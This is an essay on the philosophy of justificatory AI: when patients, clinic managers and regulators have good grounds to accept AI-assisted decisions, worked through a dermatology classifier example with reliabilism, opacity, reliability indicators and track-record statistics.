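# Justificatory AI: when patients, managers and regulators have good reason to accept AI-assisted decisions

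## The question and the people who face it

Justificatory AI is a line of work in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that studies when people have good reason to accept an output from an AI system, or from a professional who used one. It draws on epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and takes many of its examples from medicine. Recent work pays particular attention to third parties, who rely on an AI-assisted output or are affected by it but neither build nor operate the system.

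A patient sees a dermatologist about a mole. The dermatologist photographs the mole, runs the picture through a program that classifies such images as benign or malignant, examines the skin herself, and tells the patient that the mole is benign. He must then decide whether to go home or ask for a second opinion or a biopsy.

### One mole, one clinic, one market

The patient decides once, about a single case. If his cancer is missed, it goes on growing, and the clinic's success with the next hundred patients does not help him. He can see the dermatologist's manner, her certificates and perhaps a screen showing a label and a percentage, but not whether she made up her mind before or after looking at that screen, or how well the program does on skin like his.

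The clinic's manager decides whether to buy the program and then how the staff may use it, including who needs training and what happens when a dermatologist disagrees with the program. She has the vendor's documents, the price, the complaints and, if she arranged to have them kept, the clinic's own records. She considers hundreds or thousands of cases together and can accept a certain error rate. She is a borderline third party because she can also change the procedure, and her rules for using the program partly shape the results.

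A regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell the program in a whole market, and for what uses. Its officials read the manufacturer's file and the studies in it, but they do not see this clinic on a busy Friday. Any mistake they make affects every place that uses the program.

These decisions depend on one another, because the regulator's approval is one of the few things the manager and the patient can cite in support of theirs. But no decision settles the next, since a program fit for sale may suit this clinic badly, and a program that improves the clinic's diagnoses overall may be wrong about this mole. The fact that every other clinic in town has bought the same product also gives the manager little justification for using it. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, the philosopher Alvarado (2023) warns against treating popularity as justification, citing corruption as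 something widespread but unjustified.

### Predictions and other outputs

This literature counts the verdict "benign" as a prediction, although it concerns the mole as it is today. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines a prediction task in the usual formal way, as a set of possible inputs (here, images of skin), a set of possible outputs (benign or malignant) and a loss function, which assigns a number ℓ(ŷ, y) to the error of predicting ŷ when the correct answer is y. The correct answer is called the ground truth. For a mole, a pathologist typically establishes it by examining the removed tissue, so it is known only after the decision, and it may never be known if the mole is not removed.

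The loss function matters to the patient. Suppose the penalty is 1 for calling a harmless mole malignant and 20 for calling a cancer benign. A program with ten false alarms then scores 10, and a program with ten missed cancers scores 200, though each made ten mistakes. Somebody has to choose those penalties, and patients rarely take part in the choice.

The dermatologist and the program form a human-AI team, in which a person makes a prediction with the help of an AI system. The person consults the system in a set way, which Ferrario and colleagues call a protocol. Under one protocol, the dermatologist writes down her own opinion before she sees the program's output; under another, she sees the output first. The task, the doctor and the software are the same in both, but the processes differ and may produce different errors. Each process can be repeated with other images, patients and qualified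 doctors, and a single consultation is one instance of it. Reliability is the tendency to give adequate outputs across the kinds of case a process is used for, so it is a property of the process rather than of one patient's consultation about one mole.

This gap between process and instance hardly matters for AI outputs that people can check one by one. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the next month. Anyone who accepts a checked proof can ignore how often the system that found it goes wrong. People can't check a prediction this way when they make a decision,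 because only the ground truth could confirm it. Ferrario and colleagues remark that a person who already had the ground truth would have no use for the prediction.

Whether an output can be checked also depends on who receives it and how much time they have. Ferrario and colleagues describe a mathematics student, Jack, who does his exercises with a free chatbot that sometimes invents steps. He makes it produce alternative calculations, tries edge cases and compares the results with his textbook. Lloyd, who forgot the homework, asks Jack for help just before the deadline. He has not checked the answers himself and has at best checked that Jack is reliable. Ferrario and colleagues think Lloyd has some reason to accept the answers, because Jack's method has a record of catching errors, and that he would have more if anyone had tested the chatbot properly on mathematics. A patient's position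 is closer to Lloyd's than to Jack's.

### Opacity

Neither the patient nor the dermatologist can follow the program all the way from image to output. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gives the standard definition of this opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning every step that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all those steps, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to retrace.

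On this definition, opacity is relative to a person, which matters for third parties. The developer knows how the program was trained, the dermatologist knows which protocol she followed, and the patient knows neither. He could remedy part of his ignorance by asking the dermatologist whether she looked at the mole before she looked at the screen. Another part comes from the division of labour. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes KIARA, a German research project on rescue robots whose AI components draw on the work of possibly hundreds of outside developers. A police officer who steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory cannot see how well those developers tested their code. A third part of the patient's ignorance would remain whatever he was told, because nobody can survey all the arithmetic inside the classifier.

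A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many human brain processes are also opaque in Humphreys's sense: people can track the inputs and outputs but not the steps in between. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance cannot trace the steps that led to the diagnosis. If opacity alone ruled out accepting a decision, patients would have to reject such diagnoses even when no AI was involved.

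The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument from drugs in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works. Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, replies that the strength of the comparison depends on who is talking to whom. A doctor who consults a radiologist as a fellow expert will not accept "these things tend to go together" as readily as a patient who hears a treatment recommended, and outside an emergency many informed patients would not accept it either. That is a fair point about what people may want from one another, but it doesn't refute London's main observation that people who don't understand a mechanism can still have good grounds of another kind for relying on it. The difficulty is to say what those grounds are and whether a third party has them.

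### Accepting an output and having grounds for it

To accept an output is to treat it as good enough to act on for a given purpose, which may not require firm belief. The patient can accept "benign" as good enough to skip surgery this month and still photograph the mole every few weeks. Philosophers have used the word "accept" loosely; Alvarado reports a usage that does not distinguish between relying on a result, believing it and counting it as admissible. These differences matter in practice to third parties, since a manager may admit the program's output into the consultation without wanting anyone to believe it unexamined.

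Epistemic justification means having good grounds for taking something to be true, or accurate enough, which is different from its happening to be true. If the dermatologist had tossed a coin and said "benign", she might have been right, but the patient would still have had no good grounds for going home.

What counts as having a ground depends on the kind of justification, and Schmidt and Blatt distinguish two. External justification rests on facts about the process that produced a belief, above all that it tends to produce true ones, whether or not anyone knows this. Internal justification rests on reasons that the person can give. Suppose two patients at different clinics read the same leaflet and see equally calm doctors. One clinic compares its diagnoses with pathology results every quarter and retrains staff who rely too much on the program. The other installed the software three years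 ago and has not checked its diagnoses since. Both patients would give the same reasons for believing their doctors, but only the patient at the first clinic is relying on a process that deserves trust.

Ferrario and colleagues' central definition holds that a third party is justified in believing that a team's output is adequate for the task if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it. The definition extends computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies belief in a computed output whether or not anyone knows its inner workings. Read literally, it means that only the patient in the careful clinic is justified, though neither he nor the patient in the careless clinic could tell whether he is.

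Ferrario and colleagues describe a diligent dermatologist who reviews cases in which she and the program disagreed, asks colleagues when its output conflicts with clinical knowledge, and attends courses. The manufacturer publishes studies in leading journals, and the clinic audits its doctors, the AI system and the two together. Ferrario and colleagues argue that all of this carries weight for any patient who relies on her. That may be so, but the patient can see almost none of it. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that third parties lack direct access to the protocol and the evidence behind it, and they propose a reporting checklist to narrow the gap. Schmidt and Blatt go further, arguing that a theory meant to guide people's actions must work with reasons those people can access, because nobody can step outside their own point of view to inspect the facts.

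The reasons available to people can also mislead them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely believed she was a competent professional, and would have changed their minds had they known she was unqualified. They may well have been able to give reasons for their belief, but those reasons seemed to indicate training that she did not have.

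### From the user to the third party

The worry behind "justificatory AI" is somewhat older than the name, which is recent. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Google researchers Smart, James and colleagues wrote of a "justificatory black box" and asked how to reconcile it with the wide adoption of machine learning. They also asked what kind of justification such systems involve, if they are a source of knowledge at all.

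Ferrario, Facchini and Durán credit the literature they build on to two 2023 papers by Alvarado and a 2024 paper by Ferrario. Alvarado calls AI an epistemic technology, meaning that people design it for inquiry and that it works on material such as data through operations such as analysis and prediction. A classifier is supposed to extend what people can know, much as a bulldozer extends what they can do with their bodies. If he is right, a central question for anyone who uses AI is what grounds they have for taking its outputs to be true.

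Ferrario approached the question from the user's side. *Through the Sands of Time* (2023), a short conference abstract, asked what justifies people's attitudes towards the trustworthiness of AI systems. The full treatment, *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024), used the phrase "justificatory AI" for the kind of account that an answer might lead to. Its typical user is a physician with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician's confidence in the program is justified if it results from a way of assessing the program that tends to bring confidence into line with the program's actual quality. Ferrario acknowledges that users can test very little themselves. No physician runs thousands of simulated attacks on the software before treating a patient, or goes through the training data to check whether the program is fair.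 Users rely instead on certificates and other users' reports, so they share some of the third party's problem.

In their 2026 paper, Ferrario and colleagues take up the question as it faces the patient, the manager and the regulator, a perspective they present as new and only hinted at in earlier work on trust. A physician wants to know whether the program is reliable. The patient receives a decision that already combines the program's output with the physician's judgment, so he needs to know whether the two are reliable as they work together. The answers can differ. A mediocre program may do little harm, and even some good, if doctors know its weakness and therefore check more carefully and consult a colleague. Even with an excellent program, an untrained doctor can make unsafe decisions. A manufacturer's test of the program alone therefore answers the physician's question better than the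 patient's.

A related debate is about when an AI output should outweigh human expert judgment. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that even a highly reliable system's output should be added to a user's other reasons and not replace them. This advice suits someone who can weigh the AI output separately from the other reasons, but a patient usually receives only the decision that combines them.

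### Trust and permission

Much public discussion of these matters is about trust, a word that covers too much. Policy documents often use the phrase *trustworthy AI*, yet *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what it means. Durán and Pozzi distinguish trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. They also argue that trust between people involves more than reliance. A patient expects his doctor to act in his interest as well as to be competent, which is why he may feel betrayed if she fails him but only disappointed if a light bulb does.

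People don't always trust a decision when they have good reason to accept it, and they sometimes trust one without good reason. Alemi's patients did the latter. Other people don't trust a competent doctor because of prejudice about her sex or race. A survey can therefore show that patients are comfortable with AI in the clinic without showing whether the diagnoses deserve acceptance.

Whether a decision is morally permissible is a separate question. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma, in a passage that Ferrario quotes, hold that a physician has no moral justification for giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. This view makes good epistemic grounds necessary for acting well but does not make them sufficient. The dermatologist could have excellent evidence that a mole is malignant and still wrong the patient by removing it without his consent.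 The patient may also have a claim to justifiability, meaning a decision supported by reasons he can assess for himself, however the algorithm reached its result. And because it is his skin, he may turn down a verdict that he has every reason to think correct.

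## A reliable process as the ground for acceptance

One reason for the patient to go home is that the dermatologist and her program usually get moles like his right. This reasoning draws on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman argued for it in a 1979 essay, *What Is Justified Belief?* Seeing a large object nearby in good light is such a process, and wishful thinking isn't. The believer doesn't have to know how reliable the process is. A small child who sees a dog in the room is justified in believing that it is there, although she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable.

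The view that a reliable process can justify acceptance appeals to people who work with opaque computers, since it means people can be justified in believing results they will never be able to retrace.

### From Goldman to the third party

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) extended Goldman's theory to computer simulations. Under its version, called computational reliabilism, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. The paper listed four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which check that a program computes what it should and that its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions. The other two are the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the knowledge of experts.

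As Schmidt and Blatt read them, Durán and Formanek went beyond Goldman's theory by also requiring people who rely on a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. A scientist who had an excellent simulation but could not say why anyone should believe in it would not meet this requirement. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call Durán and Formanek's theory a hybrid, because it requires both a reliable process and people who can argue that the process is reliable.

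Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine and argued against its main rival, transparency. Suppose a program sorts skin lesions into melanomas, other cancers and harmless growths. To make it transparent, engineers add a second program that displays how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to the label. The physician now has a heat map or a decision tree, but she needs a reason to believe it depicts the first program correctly. The second program may be just as opaque and may leave out variables that mattered. If a third program is needed to check the second, the same question arises about the third. One could stop the regress by testing whether the heat maps correctly predict how the first program reacts to altered images. But the physician's confidence would then be based on test results, which is roughly what Durán and Jongsma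 want.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning in general. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, where "system" includes how people design, use and maintain the software. A reliable system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what the system would usually deliver over an appropriate range of cases, and contrasts this with Goldman's emphasis on frequency. If a clinic has judged its first five moles correctly, its frequency of correct judgments so far is 100%, but its propensity depends on how it would do with the other moles patients might bring in.

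The definition changed from "if" in 2018, which left room for other kinds of justification, to "if and only if" in 2026, which makes reliability the only kind. Ferrario and colleagues also use "if and only if". Their definition for third parties makes the patient's justification depend on the human-AI interaction as a whole. Under their definition for the system's user, the dermatologist is justified in taking the program's output to be adequate for a task if and only if the program itself is reliable for that task.

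"Adequate" mostly means accurate by the measure that matters in the field. Where the stakes are high, Ferrario and colleagues also require that people handle uncertainty properly, stay within the system's intended scope and strike an acceptable balance between kinds of error. If the manufacturer tested the program only on adults and a clinic uses it on a child, the label "benign" could be correct but not adequate.

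### Evidence that a process is reliable

Nobody can see a propensity, so people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. He compares this to the microscope, which people rely on because its makers followed the laws of optics, the observer knows what to look for, and other scientists can dispute her reports. Durán sorts the indicators for algorithms into three families, and Ferrario and colleagues apply the same families to the human-AI team.

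Technical performance covers error rates, data quality, fault handling and how well the software works when conditions change. For a team, it also covers whether the dermatologist catches the program's mistakes and whether results stay steady over time. Ferrario and colleagues want these figures broken down by patient group, because an average can hide large differences between groups. If a clinic misjudges 2% of 900 moles on light skin and 20% of 100 moles on dark skin, its overall error rate is 3.8%, far below the rate for patients with dark skin. Durán's example of a failure in technical performance is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough and had built in no backup safety mechanism. The error messages were cryptic, and the operators had not learned how to respond to them.

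A process fits with domain knowledge if it is a sensible way of answering the question. For the mole, one would ask whether "malignant" in the training data meant that a pathologist had found cancer or only that some doctor had suspected it, and whether a photograph contains enough information, since the dermatologist may know that the mole has grown since last year. The balance between missed cancers and false alarms should be one that dermatologists would defend. Durán adds that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. This shows that a hospital cannot simply rely on evidence from another country, though it doesn't by itself show whether the system or the local doctors were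 right.

Social scrutiny, which Durán calls the "social construction of reliability", consists of the arguments through which communities come to accept or reject a system and its outputs. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and might harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted this limit, work on the drug continued, and laboratory tests supported their original belief. Durán counts the dispute as an indicator of reliability because it helped to settle which errors people could tolerate and under what conditions.

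Ferrario and colleagues locate social scrutiny in the workplace rather than in journals. Their indicators include staff training, a clear division of tasks, incident reports, audits and the handling of software updates. If the manufacturer updates the program and nobody tells the dermatologist, what she has learned about its weaknesses may no longer apply.

These families overlap. Durán discusses a model that predicted pneumonia risk and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively and more of them survived. A doctor who sent such a patient home because of the rating would be making a dangerous mistake. Durán puts the case under social scrutiny, since physicians and the model's designers had different assumptions about what a prediction should offer. It fits at least as well under domain knowledge,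 because the model estimated risk under the usual care and doctors needed to know the risk without that care.

A more serious problem is that Durán does not decide whether an indicator makes a process more reliable or only shows that it is reliable. Training a dermatologist can make her team better, but an audit only measures how good the team is unless somebody acts on the findings, and a published study may concern an older version of the program. The patient therefore can't simply count indicators, because a clinic could add many of them without missing fewer cancers. Durán also gives no rule for weighing indicators against one another. He says that their weight depends on the context and on the aims and values at stake, and acknowledges that he leaves conflicts between them unresolved. A manager choosing between a vendor with better error rates and one with better training can learn from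 the theory what to look at, but not which should count for more.

### The face classifier

Durán's argument that accuracy is not enough relies on a notorious 2016 study, in which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using only facial features, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and scored 0.9540.

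The 0.9540 is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. Durán takes it to mean that about 95% of the labels were correct. It actually means that if one photograph is drawn at random from each group, the network gives the "criminal" face the higher score about 95% of the time. The share of correct labels depends on the score above which a face is labelled "criminal". Suppose a network gave every "criminal" face 0.7 and every other face 0.6. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but if its users labelled everyone above 0.5 a criminal, they would be right about some 730 people and wrong about 1,120, an accuracy of roughly 40%.

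The result was still striking, and Wu and Zhang tried to rule out the obvious explanation, that the network had merely memorised its examples. They assigned the two labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. They also considered the lighting, angle and clothing in the photographs, and later they retrained every layer and changed the network's design, with much the same result. So the network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of pictures, but the random-label test could not show what it was. If people in one set had tended to smile more, a network that detected smiles would have passed the same test.

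Durán gives several reasons why none of this justified believing that a particular person was a criminal. Predictions can be accurate even when the theory behind them is wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. Researchers can also raise a score by choosing favourable data and settings. His main objection is that the network had no connection with anything people know about crime. What counts as a crime depends on laws, and who commits one depends partly on social and economic conditions, but the network's only input was faces. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks transparency would not have helped, because showing the facial measurements the network used would explain how it produced the label "criminal" without giving any reason to believe it.

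The network poses a puzzle for reliabilists. If it would label most people correctly, then by Durán's definition it is reliable and belief in its outputs is justified, however silly its method looks. Durán could answer that the network is not reliable, and in a footnote he doubts that it would do as well on larger and more varied data. Or he could answer that reliability requires more than correct outputs, as he suggests when he writes that a reliable system must follow the indicators. The first answer is better because it keeps his definition. A high score on 1,850 photographs is grounds for expecting the same on other faces only if there is some reason to think the pattern will hold, and here there was none.

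The labels were also flawed, because the police may want someone who is innocent and many people who commit crimes are never convicted. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the network could predict a person's legal record. The mole classifier is in a better position if pathologists labelled its images, because it is then scored against what the patient wants to know. If a doctor had labelled the harmless moles at a glance, the classifier would partly be learning to imitate that doctor.

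Durán does allow that data analysis without built-in theory can support justified belief, provided that experts then check the results against their other knowledge. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that has no medical concepts built into it and proposes a drug. Researchers should not believe the proposal straight away, but they could come to believe it after clinical trials. He notes that this moves the reliability from the algorithm to the people who interpret its results. Ferrario and colleagues assess the team for a similar reason.

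### Two patients who test the definition

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard objections to reliabilism include that a reliable process may not be enough for justification and may not be necessary for it. Both objections apply to the third-party definition.

The best-known case against treating reliability as sufficient for justification comes from a 1980 paper by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the American president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought Norman was unjustified, because from Norman's point of view the belief was no better than a hunch.

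Norman's counterpart at the clinic is a patient who gets a message from an unknown number that reads "Mole benign." It comes from a careful clinic with an excellent human-AI team, but he has forgotten that anyone was going to write. He believes the message because he believes whatever appears on his phone, and he would have believed a prankster too. He is justified on the third-party definition, because a reliable team produced the output and the definition includes no condition that he must meet himself.

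Goldman had already added a condition in 1979 that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led him to drop it. Such a way of thinking was available in this case, since the patient could have asked himself who was writing. In 1986 Goldman argued similarly that someone with no sign of being clairvoyant has good reason to doubt that he is. Ferrario and colleagues' definition contains no such condition, but they could add one without much trouble, because they describe the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat them.

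A reliabilist can also reply that the patient's belief came from a longer process, which combines the clinic's work with his habit of believing messages, and that this longer process is unreliable. Goldman's theory and the 2018 definition both support this reply because they require the belief itself to come from a reliable process. The third-party definition requires this only of the team's output, so the gullible patient still satisfies it. However, the reply depends on deciding which description of a process is right. This difficulty, called the generality problem, also affects track records.

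The opposite case is a patient who does everything right. He checks the dermatologist's licence, asks at what point she looks at the screen, reads a good study of the program and obtains the clinic's latest audit, which shows almost no missed cancers. But a fault in the clinic's database drops every case in which the pathologist contradicted the diagnosis, and the team actually misses a third of all melanomas. Nobody has lied and no patient could have found the fault, but on the third-party definition his belief is still unjustified.

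Philosophers discuss a more extreme version, the new evil demon problem. A demon gives someone a lifetime of experiences just like ours, all of them false. Her eyesight gives her only false beliefs about her surroundings, so according to simple reliabilism those beliefs are unjustified. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. She responds to her experiences exactly as we respond to ours, and it seems unfair to fault her for a deception she cannot detect.

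Goldman replied in two ways. In 1986 he proposed judging a process by how it performs in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. Checking licences and audits is a good way to choose a doctor in such a world, even if it failed this patient. In 1988 he distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which a person has when he blamelessly uses an unreliable process and cannot tell that it is unreliable. The patient with the false audit would have only weak justification, and the same is probably true of many patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist.

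The reply about normal worlds changes the subject, because it supports the patient's way of choosing whom to believe, not the team's way of reaching a verdict. The man with the anonymous message had a good team but a bad way of accepting verdicts, while the man with the false audit had the reverse. Ferrario and colleagues set out to explain when it is reasonable for a patient or a manager to accept a team's output, but their definition concerns only the team's process. On that definition, a verdict can be justified without being reasonable for the patient to accept, or reasonable to accept without being justified.

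A reliabilist can accept this. Reading audits is sensible only because clinics with good audits tend to miss fewer cancers, so even the careful patient is trying to find a reliable team. The team's reliability affects his risk of harm, and his evidence affects whether anyone could fairly blame him for going home. The two are harder to separate for a regulator, whose officials can demand the raw records and send inspectors. Officials who accepted the same audit without using those powers would have less of an excuse than the patient.

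### Who forms the belief

Schmidt and Blatt start from the user and reach a related conclusion, that reliability is relative to the person who forms the belief. They point out that Durán and Formanek attributed reliability to the computational process but defined it in terms of beliefs, and a computer's output becomes a belief only after a person has read and interpreted it. In their example of the rescue robot, a screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as proof that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious about the number and looks again. The same output may therefore be part of a reliable process for the expert and an unreliable one for the novice.

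Their second example is the robot's radiation map. Its developers designed it to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation may also come from other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays without any sign of this on the map. A police officer who knows these limits can form reliable beliefs from the map, but one who doesn't could walk into danger even if every reading were correct for what the map measures.

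Reliability is still an empirical matter, because researchers can test how well developers, trained officers and untrained officers do with the same map. Schmidt and Blatt also retain what they call computer reliability, the system's own rate of correct results, and the reliability of the whole process depends heavily on it. They note that Durán has since acknowledged that the process includes more than the algorithm, but they complain that he does not pursue the consequences.

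Ferrario and colleagues follow up one of them by including the dermatologist in the process, but not the patient. When she tells the patient that his mole is benign, she may mean that it shows no sign of cancer and that he should come back if it changes. He may take her to mean that he can forget about it. Only her belief would then come from a reliable process, although they use the same word. If Schmidt and Blatt are right about the police officer, the same reasoning should apply to the patient, and the way a clinic words its results would partly determine whether his belief is reliable.

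### Alvarado's objections

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties for the theory. One concerns the transmission of warrant, the support that makes a belief justified. The indicators belong to many things, such as a testing method, a research team or a training course, and it is not obvious how their merits pass to a particular output. A university with an excellent reputation may still employ a bad lecturer. Similarly, the manufacturer could deserve its standing and the dermatologist their certificates, even if the two work badly together.

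Ferrario and colleagues reply that a claim of reliability needs many indicators of different kinds, published in a checklist that people can read and dispute. This makes it harder for a clinic to rely on one flattering number. It doesn't fully meet the objection, since a long list of indicators may support the claim no better than a short one. Evidence that connects the indicators to results would help, such as a finding that clinics with a certain kind of training miss fewer melanomas.

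Alvarado also argues that an artefact's reliability depends indispensably on its internal features, while computational reliabilism is concerned mainly with what surrounds it. Ferrario and colleagues reply that they do not deny that internal features matter, but treat access to them as one contribution to the case for reliability, often an optional one, alongside the protocol, the user's skill and the way the institution is run. People can often find out how well a program works without looking inside it, even though something inside it makes it work well or badly.

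Yet Durán's treatment of the face classifier suggests that some inside knowledge is necessary. He could criticise the network because he knew that it used only facial features. An outsider who saw only its scores might have been impressed. Knowing what goes into a program and what its categories mean is much less than retracing its calculations, but it is still knowledge of the program's insides. Schmidt and Blatt take this middle position. They want certifiers, at least, to receive a "construction model", which lists a system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems that the developers foresee. They rely on Alvarado's point that one needs some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors".

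Alvarado's remaining objection also concerns the sources of error. An outside test can show how often a system fails without showing why, and people who don't know why it fails may be unable to tell where it will fail next. A University of Oregon article, *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, compares such algorithms with pigeons, which people can quickly train to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. Alvarado argues there that neither would be an excuse for getting rid of radiologists. A consistent reliabilist has to accept that a reliable enough pigeon could justify a belief about a tumour. But a pigeon can't explain its mistakes, whereas when a radiologist misses a tumour, a colleague can ask what she was looking at and perhaps correct the habit that misled her.

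Ferrario and colleagues answer that institutions can anticipate, detect and deal with failures through monitoring, second opinions on difficult cases and controls on software updates. This is a reasonable answer for errors that are discovered soon and happen often enough to form a pattern. It is weaker for the rare but grave errors that Durán discusses in separate work, and weaker still when the team wrongly calls a mole benign. The patient goes home, no pathologist examines the tissue, and the clinic has no error to record. If he is diagnosed with melanoma two years later, it may be at a different clinic, and the program may have changed twice by then.

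## What a track record shows about a single case

A clinic that follows up its patients can build a track record by comparing its past verdicts with what turned out to be correct. People often summarize this record as accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right. If a clinic is 90% accurate, the chance that a particular patient's verdict is right could easily be 99% or 8%, though the patient may assume it is 90%.

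### From accuracy to one verdict

Suppose the dermatologist and her program have judged 1,000 moles, and pathologists have examined every one and found 50 (5%) malignant. The team's sensitivity, the share of malignant moles that it calls malignant, is 90%, so it finds 45 cancers and misses 5. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it calls benign, is also 90%, so it correctly calls 855 harmless moles benign and wrongly calls the other 95 malignant.

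The team has therefore diagnosed 140 patients as malignant and been right about 45 of them, or 32%. It has diagnosed 860 as benign and been right about 855, or 99.4%. The 90% is an average over both groups of patients, not the accuracy for either group.

These shares also depend on who comes to the clinic. Suppose a second clinic offers free checks to anyone who walks in, and only 1% of the moles it sees are malignant. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its record would look quite different:

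| | 5% malignant | 1% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless moles cleared | 855 of 950 | 891 of 990 |
| "Malignant" verdicts that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| "Benign" verdicts that are right | 855 of 860 (99.4%) | 891 of 892 (99.9%) |
| All verdicts that are right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

In general, if a share p of the moles is malignant, the probability that a "malignant" verdict is right is

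sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

For the second clinic this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.08. The figure is low because harmless moles outnumber cancers there by 99 to 1. Among 1,000 moles, the team correctly flags nine of the ten cancers but also flags about 99 harmless moles.

The 99.9% for "benign" verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because someone who called every mole benign without looking would be right 99% of the time at the second clinic and 95% at the first. He would be more accurate overall than the team at both. The team gives the patient a better estimate of his risk. At the first clinic, his risk of cancer is 1 in 20 before anyone looks at the mole, 1 in 172 after a "benign" verdict and about 1 in 3 after a "malignant" one. A risk of 1 in 3 may be ample reason for a biopsy, even though the mole is probably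 harmless.

This is awkward for a definition that makes the patient's justification depend on whether the team is reliable. The team at the first clinic is reliable when it says "benign" and unreliable when it says "malignant", so calling the whole team either reliable or unreliable would mislead one of the two groups of patients.

### How much a short record can show

These figures also come from a limited number of cases. The team found 45 of 50 cancers, but with another 50 it might have found 41 or 48. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The interval for sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. At the second clinic, the team found 9 of 10 cancers, and the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. That clinic also judged 1,000 moles, but only the malignant ones provide evidence about sensitivity.

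Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about a team's miss rate. If a team misses each melanoma with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 melanomas without a miss, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3%, meaning that a team with a higher miss rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of catching all 100. To lower the bound to 1%, the team would need to catch about 300 melanomas in a row, which would require examining about 6,000 moles at the first clinic and 30,000 at the second.

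The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed a miss. If the first clinic sent only the 140 suspicious moles to a pathologist, its records would show 45 cancers found and none missed. The rule would then put the miss rate at no more than about 7%, when it is really 10%.

### Which past cases count

A long, accurately reported track record helps a patient only if it consists of cases like his, and it isn't obvious which cases those are. He may be over sixty, have dark skin and have a mole that has grown since last year. Suppose that 30% of growing moles are malignant and that the team judges them as well as it judges other moles. A "benign" verdict about a growing mole is then wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the first clinic's patients as a whole. Both figures are correct, and he belongs to both groups. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because that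 group contains only his own mole, and the team's success rate on it is either 100% or 0%.

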